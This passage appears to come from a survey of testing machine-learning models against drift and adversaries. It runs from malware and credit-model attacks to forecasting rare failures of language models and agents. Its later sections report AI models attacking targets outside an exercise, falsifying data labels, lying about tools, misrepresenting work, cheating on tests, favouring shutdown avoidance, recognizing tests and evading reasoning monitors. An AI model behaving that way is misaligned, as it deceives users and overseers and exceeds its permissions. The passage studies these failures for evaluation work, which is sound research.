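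These figures come from a replay of old data. The retrained detectors were never deployed, so no malware author tried to get past them. Had they been deployed, authors would have faced a new detector each month and could have adapted to each one. That might have lowered the scores, or the frequent changes might have raised them by making the detector's weaknesses harder to find.

### Twelve years of apps

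*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) is one of two newer datasets that cover 2013 to 2025, except for 2015. It contains just over a million Android apps. The researchers trained four standard models on apps from 2013 and 2014. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, did best on apps from those years, with an F1 of 97%. Its average F1 fell to 59% for 2016 and 2017, and to 47% for 2018 to 2025. These scores may exaggerate the decline, because the researchers found relatively little malware for some of the later years, and a smaller share of malware lowers F1 even if the detector works just as well. But the percentage of malware that the model missed doesn't depend on how many of the apps are malware, and it rose from under 2% to 51% and then 64%.

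*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives three kinds of information about each of 858,859 apps: its declared features and code, its behavior when run, and the pattern of calls between its functions. In the later years, combining them gave LightGBM an F1 of 48%, compared with 36% for the best single kind. The paper also tests a method that updates the detector monthly with up to 400 newly labeled apps. With only the declared features and code, the method's F1 was 96% for 2014, 87% for 2016 and 2017, and 71% for 2018 to 2025.

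It is hard to say how much of this decline opponents caused. Haque and colleagues consider the changing tactics of malware authors the most important source of drift. Their example is SoumniBot, malware that garbles the file that declares an app's components and permissions, so that analysis tools cannot read it properly. But Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones, probably because Android and programming habits had changed. In LAMDA, the share of harmless apps that LightGBM wrongly flagged fell slightly, so nearly all the decline came from missed malware. The misses could result from deliberate disguise or from a shift to different kinds of malware.

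A detector's F1 can drop sharply even without years of evasion. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from Google Play and tested it on apps from other stores, without splitting the data by date. Its F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.78 when both sets came from Google Play.

Windows malware seems to change more slowly. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model trained on the first three of 14 months of data kept an AUC of at least 0.9986 throughout. But the AUC did not reveal two problems. The researchers had set the alarm threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but it flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Families that the model had never seen also grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the model caught 70% to 96% of these, depending on the month, compared with 97% to 99% of known families.

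### Evasions that the records leave out

Successful evasions are also the most likely to be missing from the data. The Android studies take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that checks each file with many antivirus programs. TESSERACT, LAMDA and McNdroid all count an app as malicious if at least four programs flag it and as harmless if none does, and they discard the rest. Chow and colleagues found that this rule excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that at least one program had flagged. Some of the excluded apps are false alarms, but others are malware that most of the programs missed.

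Chow and colleagues measured the effect by rebuilding two datasets with different thresholds. In one, lowering the threshold from 15 programs to 2 reduced the AUT of the detector HCC from 0.84 to 0.77. In the other, changing the threshold made no statistically significant difference to the average.

Malware that fools every antivirus program is labeled harmless in these datasets. If a new detector catches it, the test counts a false alarm. Antivirus companies catch up eventually, and Kan and colleagues cite evidence that their verdicts settle after about a year. The newest data therefore have the least reliable labels, although they are the most useful for rolling validation. Fraud records have a similar flaw, because a bank records a fraudulent payment as an ordinary one if it never notices the fraud.

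Opponents can even interfere with the time order. Many datasets, including TESSERACT's, date an app by a timestamp inside its file, and the app's developer can change that timestamp. Kan and colleagues checked 25,000 of their apps and found that the timestamps matched the dates VirusTotal first recorded them. Chow and colleagues nevertheless advise using the date an app appeared in a store, partly because old malware often returns years later.

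### Credit models in calm and stressed markets

A tester can attack the model directly, without relying on past opponents, and compare the damage under different conditions. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Samruddhi Baviskar, December 2025) does this with loans from the online lender Lending Club. Baviskar sorted loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, which gave 166,027 loans from calm periods (VIX below 15) and 100,976 from stressed periods (VIX above 20). Baviskar then trained a separate LightGBM model on each group and tested it on 2,000 other loans from the same group. The attack was a ten-step gradient search that could change each input by up to 0.1.

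| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| AUC without attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Accuracy without attack | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy under attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Average rise in predicted loss per loan under attack | $334 | $320 |

The attack reduced AUC by 0.0877 in the stressed group and by 0.0446 in the calm group. Baviskar concludes that market stress nearly doubles a model's vulnerability. But accuracy fell slightly more in the calm group, and predicted losses rose more there, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

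An AUC of 1.0000 is a more serious problem. Nobody could rank borrowers perfectly from an application form, since some default because they later fall ill or lose a job. Baviskar attributes the score to how easily the chosen inputs separate the two groups, but it is more likely that at least one input reveals the outcome. Lending Club's public files include columns filled in after the loan was made, such as the total repaid and the amount recovered after a default. If the models used one of these columns, the attack may have consisted largely of altering it, which no applicant could do when applying.

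At least one of the reported figures is also impossible. The calm model supposedly missed only 2.9% of defaulters when it flagged the riskiest 10% of loans. But 17.4% of borrowers defaulted, so even a perfect model that flags 10% of loans must miss at least 42% of defaulters.

The method of attack raises further doubts, because a decision tree's prediction changes only in jumps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. A tree may, for example, treat all incomes between $40,000 and $50,000 alike. Baviskar estimated the gradient by raising each input by 0.0001 and checking whether the prediction changed. The estimate can be nonzero only if the tree has a cutoff within that distance. Otherwise the attack leaves the input alone, even if a slightly larger change would have reversed the decision. A search that moves each input past the next cutoff would suit trees better.

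The attack caused many errors, but largely ones that a dishonest applicant would not want. In the calm group, the model misclassified 40.6% of loans under attack. Since only 17.4% of borrowers defaulted, at least 23% of all the loans were good ones that the model classified as bad. Predicted losses also rose, and Baviskar calculated them from the model's own default probabilities. This suggests that the attack raised those probabilities, whereas a broker would want to lower them.

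The study is therefore weak evidence that market stress makes credit models easier to attack. It also cannot show how well a model built in calm times would withstand attacks in a later crisis, because it tested each model only on a random split of loans from the model's own group.

### When the model changes the data

Even perfect records of past opponents would not show how people respond to a new model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A special case of this influence is when people alter their applications to suit the model.

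In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution that results when a model with settings *θ* is in use. The data are *ε*-sensitive to the model if, for any two settings *θ* and *θ*′,

*W*(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε* ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖

The right-hand side contains the distance between the two models' settings. On the left, *W* is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the cases in one population would have to move to match the other. A small *ε* means that a slight change to the model can have only a slight effect on the people it judges.

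Suppose that a bank retrains its model again and again, each time on the data that the previous version produced. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the models settle on a single stable version if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

*γ* measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the best settings, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable version by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

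In an invented example, 10% of a group of borrowers default before the bank uses any model. The bank then predicts a default rate *p* for the group and bases the interest rate on it, which moves the true default rate to 10% + 0.25*p*. The first model predicts 10%, and 12.5% default. The second predicts 12.5%, and 13.1% default. The predictions settle at 13.3%. Here *ε* is 0.25 and, if the bank minimizes squared error, *γ*/*β* is 1, so each round reduces the gap between the prediction and 13.3% to a quarter of its previous size.

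If the condition does not hold, retraining may go on forever. Suppose a fraud model can block payments through only one of two channels. It blocks the first, so the fraudsters move to the second. After retraining, it blocks the second, and they move back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss has a single, clearly defined minimum, which is not normally true of a neural network's weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the data as depending on the model's predictions instead of its weights.

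Rolling validation on old data cannot detect any of this. In the loan example, the default rate was 10% in every quarter before deployment, so the first model would have predicted it perfectly in every window. The 2.5-point error appeared only after the bank started using the model. The old records come from *D* under the old model, or under no model, but the bank needs to know *D* under the new one.

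Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants shows how this applies to opponents. Each applicant changes a figure *x*, such as the number of open credit lines, to

*x*′ = *x* − *εθ*

where *θ* is the weight that the model gives to that figure when predicting default, and a larger *ε* means that changes are cheaper to make. If the old model gave credit lines a weight of zero, nobody had a reason to misreport them, and they look like a reliable predictor in the old records. If the new model gives them a weight of 2 and *ε* is 0.5, every applicant reports one fewer.

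A bank that has used several models could estimate *ε* by comparing the applications it received under each, but the economy and the bank's customers will have changed too. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory leaves out the case in which no model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That is unrealistic for opponents, who may need months to find a weakness and then use it every day.

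### Attacks within each window, and trial releases

Kan and colleagues describe attacks on a model as an artificial worst case of concept drift. A tester can combine attacks with drift by attacking each model in a rolling test.

1. Train the detector on apps from before the cut-off date, using only labels available by then.
2. Take the malicious apps from the next period.
3. For each app that the detector catches, search for changes that would get it past the detector. Allow only changes that leave the malware working, such as adding unused code.
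4. Record how many changes each app needed, then move to the next cut-off.

The number of allowed changes serves as the severity. The table gives invented results, with the share of malware caught in each cell.

| Quarter | Unchanged | Up to 5 changes | Up to 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 85% | 61% |
| Second | 90% | 78% | 40% |
| Third | 89% | 52% | 12% |

With a tolerance of 70%, the detector passes every quarter on the recorded malware, and its score falls by only three points. But the instability boundary drops from between 5 and 20 changes in the first two quarters to below 5 in the third. Ordinary rolling validation would not have shown that the detector had become much easier to evade.

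This test attacks the right model and starts from recent malware. Its results still depend on how good the search is and on the tester's list of possible changes. It also cannot show how the model affects outcomes, such as defaults caused by a higher interest rate.

Those effects appear only when the model is in use, so the remaining option is a limited trial. A bank could send a random 5% of applications to the new model and the rest to the old one. Both groups face the same economy, so a lasting difference in defaults or suspicious applications would come from the new model.

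Small trials, however, provide little information about rare events. If the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, a three-month trial at 5% covers 1,250. With a fraud rate of 1%, only 12 or 13 of these would be fraudulent, too few to distinguish reliably between a model that misses 10% of fraud and one that misses 30%. Fraudsters also have little reason to study a model that handles one application in twenty. The bank can address both problems by raising the share in stages and checking at each stage whether the new model misses more fraud than before. Each increase brings in more fraudulent applications and raises the reward for defeating the model.

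## Whether a finite test predicts the failures of language models and agents in use

A staged release can expose a loan model to a few thousand applications before every customer depends on it. For language models, the difference in volume between testing and use is much larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions a day. At one billion a day, users send more requests every second than a 10,000-request test contains.

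The perturbations also differ, and can include rewording a question, putting the same facts in a table instead of a paragraph, or making a tool return an error. The answer may change even without a perturbation, because a language model normally picks each word at random, choosing likelier words more often. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, take many steps in a row. If each of 50 steps has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, about 5% of runs contain an error.

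### Variation between prompts and between runs

Two agents can have the same failure rate but behave very differently. Suppose Agent A fails one run in ten on every task, while Agent B always succeeds at nine tenths of the tasks and always fails at the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Succeeds in all of eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Succeeds in at least one of eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |

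Agent A is more useful when someone can check each result, because a second or third attempt nearly always works. If nobody checks, a company may prefer Agent B, since the company can find out which tasks that agent fails at and give those to someone else.

Let *p* be the chance that a given prompt fails in one run, and *q* the average of *p* over all prompts. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result has two parts:

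*q*(1 − *q*) = Var(*p*) + mean of *p*(1 − *p*)

Var(*p*) measures how much the prompts differ, and the last term measures chance variation between runs of the same prompt. Var(*p*) is zero for Agent A, and the last term is zero for Agent B.

With *m* prompts and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the measured failure rate is

√(Var(*p*)/*m* + (mean of *p*(1 − *p*))/(*mk*))

Suppose that a fifth of the prompts fail half the time and the others never fail. Running 1,000 prompts once each gives an average failure rate with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for running 100 prompts ten times each. New prompts therefore improve the estimate of the average more than repeated runs do.

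Separating the two kinds of variation takes at least two runs per prompt. In this example, both runs fail on 5% of the prompts. If all prompts were equally likely to fail, both runs would fail on only 1% of them (10% of 10%). The difference, 0.04, is Var(*p*). A tester can measure variation from rewording in the same way, by writing several versions of each question and running each at least twice. If most of the variation is between versions, a score from a single wording poorly predicts how the model will handle other people's wordings.

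### Changes to instructions and tools

Changing the wording of the instructions can change how often a model fails by far more than chance would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet use, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

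AISI chose this edit deliberately, so the result doesn't show what effect random rewording would have. As with gaps in sensor readings, the overall failure rate depends on how often each perturbation occurs, which here means how many users mention the internet.

Instructions can also change how much models differ. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted bad outcomes such as unauthorized purchases and leaked data. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. When the instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy therefore reduced the ratio between the two models' rates from more than five to less than three.

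Repeated runs of one task can reveal failures that a short test would miss. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a short test would probably catch its failure. GPT-6 Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. All these runs used one task, so they reveal little about other tasks.

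Testers can also perturb an agent's tools. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model receives a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool does not work. The model fails if its final answer does not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

An agent may also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test software or broke the rules of a task more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's score therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. METR also believes that a test's prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate depends on both the model and the test setup.

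### Ten thousand tests and a million requests

If a model fails on 1 request in 100,000, the chance that a test of 10,000 requests shows no failure is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. A million independent requests produce ten failures on average, and the chance that they produce none is about 1 in 22,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 10,000 requests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 0.03%, which allows up to about 300 failures in a million requests.

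This calculation assumes that requests fail independently. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents built on the same model share a risk that does not average out as the number of agents grows. Suppose that a million requests consist of 100 different requests, each sent by 10,000 identical agents, and that all copies of a request succeed or fail together. The average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99.9% chance of no failures and a 0.1% chance that at least 10,000 agents fail at once, so a long period without failures is weak evidence of safety.

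Even with independent requests, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has that chance of failing, or that one prompt in 100,000 fails every time. Most real cases probably lie in between, with a few prompts much riskier than the rest. If so, a tester can look for prompts that came close to failing and use them to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a larger set will be.

### Forecasting from near misses

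Jones and colleagues use a request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior, to measure how close the request came to failing. Like *s*(*x*) in the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, this probability gives graded scores to requests that all passed. To use a test of 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000, a tester would take the following steps.

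1. Draw 1,000 requests from the distribution the model will face in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each request. The tester can run it many times and count the bad answers, or read the probability of one specific bad answer directly from the model.
3. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. The top one stands for the worst 1 in 1,000 requests, and the tenth for the worst 1 in 100.
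5. Fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1 in *n* requests has a score of at least *ψ*.
6. Set *n* to 100,000, solve for *ψ*, and convert it back with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line in step 5 approximately straight at high scores.

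In an invented example, the test of 1,000 requests gives the first two rows of the table, and the line gives the rest.

| Worst request among | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | Forecast |

The probabilities are 10^−8, 10^−4, 10^−2, 10^−1 and 10^−0.5, so the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in use. No request in the test had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, but the forecast for 100,000 requests includes one with a 1 in 10 chance.

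The same line also yields two other forecasts. One is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of *n* requests once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single request is likely to fail, because many small chances add up.

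### The forecasts against the outcomes

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the result for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, and usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

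The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the figure was 86%. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small (under 0.02) because most of the probabilities were tiny, but a developer could not have known in advance which forecasts would miss badly.

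A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the requests instead of only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the worst request 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many requests would exceed a threshold, where average errors were 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude for the bell curve and about 0.8 for the Gumbel method.

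The researchers also ran a more realistic test, sampling 100 to 500 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting how many contained a key term. The average error for the worst request was 0.17 on the probability scale, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This test needs many samples, because with only 100 answers per request, most requests with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bad answer produce none and look perfectly safe.

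The method also works without hostile users. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants with different jobs and personalities. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with a bad option, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The forecast for the worst system prompt had an average error of 0.05, but the error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test sample had made the bad option the more likely answer. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the test has shown no failure. Multiple-choice answers may differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

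The forecasts depend on only ten requests, so chance strongly affects them. In the invented example, if the worst request in the test had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be 1.1% instead of 10%. A test may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. And if one request in 50,000 is completely different, such as one in a language where the model's safety training works poorly, a test of 1,000 has a 98% chance of including none. A line fitted to the other requests then can't predict how the model will respond to requests of that kind.

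Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because a larger check would have needed millions or billions of requests. They also assumed that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. People who keep trying can use random variation to search for a success, so they can succeed far more often than a forecast for random requests suggests.

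### Questions from after the training date

Some of the requests that a model receives in use concern events that happened after its training data ended. The simplest counterpart of rolling validation is to test the model on questions whose answers became known only after that date. For example, if the data end in June, a tester can ask in October about a court ruling from August, which the model cannot have memorized.

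The date has to apply to all the information available to the model. Developers may continue to train a model on newer material after the main training run, and an agent with a search tool can look up the August ruling. Each question is also useful only briefly, since the next model may learn the answer from its training data. Live forecasting benchmarks avoid this by collecting predictions before the outcomes exist.

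As in the rain gauge study, a difference between scores on old and new questions may come partly from difficulty instead of memorization. A tester can check by giving both sets to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If its scores also differ, part of the gap comes from the difficulty of the questions. Even when memorization is ruled out, the scores mainly measure what the model can work out, not how often it will mislead a user or exceed its instructions in an ordinary conversation.

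### Replaying recent conversations

A developer can estimate a new model's failure rates before release by having it continue conversations that people recently had with the old model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this.

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep everything up to and including each message.
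2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new types of misbehavior.
4. Have another model grade each response for every known type, and use the resulting rates as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. In the main test, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehavior in GPT-5.4 by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. They registered their first forecasts before the release. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the replay and revised the forecasts. The table shows some of the revised forecasts, as cases per 100,000 responses.

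| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

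The replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted a large drop, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

Across three releases, Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some types of misbehavior are always far more common than others. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the observed rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the old model's rates. On the researchers' preregistered measure, the replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

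Replay was more useful when rates changed. Among the types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its prediction was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases. The researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, both methods gave predictions for 13 changes of at least that size. Replay got the direction right for 12 of them and the standard tests for 7, about as many as a coin toss would. This supports the samplers' objection that inputs chosen to cause failures are a poor guide to how common failures are.

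To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The rates should have matched those in real use, so any differences had to come from the replay software. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Over these releases, flaws in the simulation caused more error than changes in how people used the models.

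OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives better figures for the replay itself. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehavior. These figures do not measure whether the forecasts came true. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software. A developer who wants a record of past accuracy has to keep the old software running long enough to score its forecasts.

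The same model grades both the replay and the real conversations, so the two could agree closely even if the grader misses some misbehavior in both. With about 700,000 responses, Williams and colleagues could rule out new types of misbehavior that occur more often than about once in 35,000 responses, assuming their search finds anything that appears at least ten times. A replay of one million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million. To find such rare failures, the researchers suggest a form of importance sampling that favors risky conversations.

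Outsiders can use the method on public conversations, though less accurately. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, the replay correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and send requests to other computers. A developer cannot let an untested model repeat these actions on live systems, because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. To check the imitation, Williams and colleagues showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same coding task. At first, the judge mistook the simulation for the real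 continuation in only 11.6% of cases. When the imitating model was also given access to the original files, past tool responses and the original conversation, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor counted serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks are independent, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. However, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

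OpenAI has so far given little evidence on whether such forecasts for agents come true. An earlier replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its own staff used the model. OpenAI warns that outside customers may use the models differently.

### When a model recognizes the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may be false if the model can tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It recognized the tests by obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

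A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it while working. A monitor that read the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found explicit remarks that its behavior was being tested in 27% of runs in one set of tests for scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often recognized that it was being tested.

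A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or more carelessly because it believes that nothing is real. In the AISI exercises, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this influenced the attacks. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 12% overstates the danger. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake could still attack real ones.

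More trials do not correct this bias. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those. A test of 10,000 runs will show about 10 failures, or 0.1%. This estimate will have a small standard error but be only a tenth of the true rate. If the tester could remove every run in which the model recognized the test, the remaining runs would give the correct 1%. If a monitor finds only half of the recognized runs, the remaining runs give 0.18%.

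OpenAI made this kind of correction in its replay of coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models. Among the tasks where neither model showed such signs, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. This makes it less likely that recognition explains the improvement, but the correction covers only recognition that the models put into words.

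The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than the previous release, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, testers should assume that future versions always know when they are being tested. The reported trend does not establish that they will, but it makes it riskier to assume that test recognition did not affect a run just because the model's reasoning does not mention a test.
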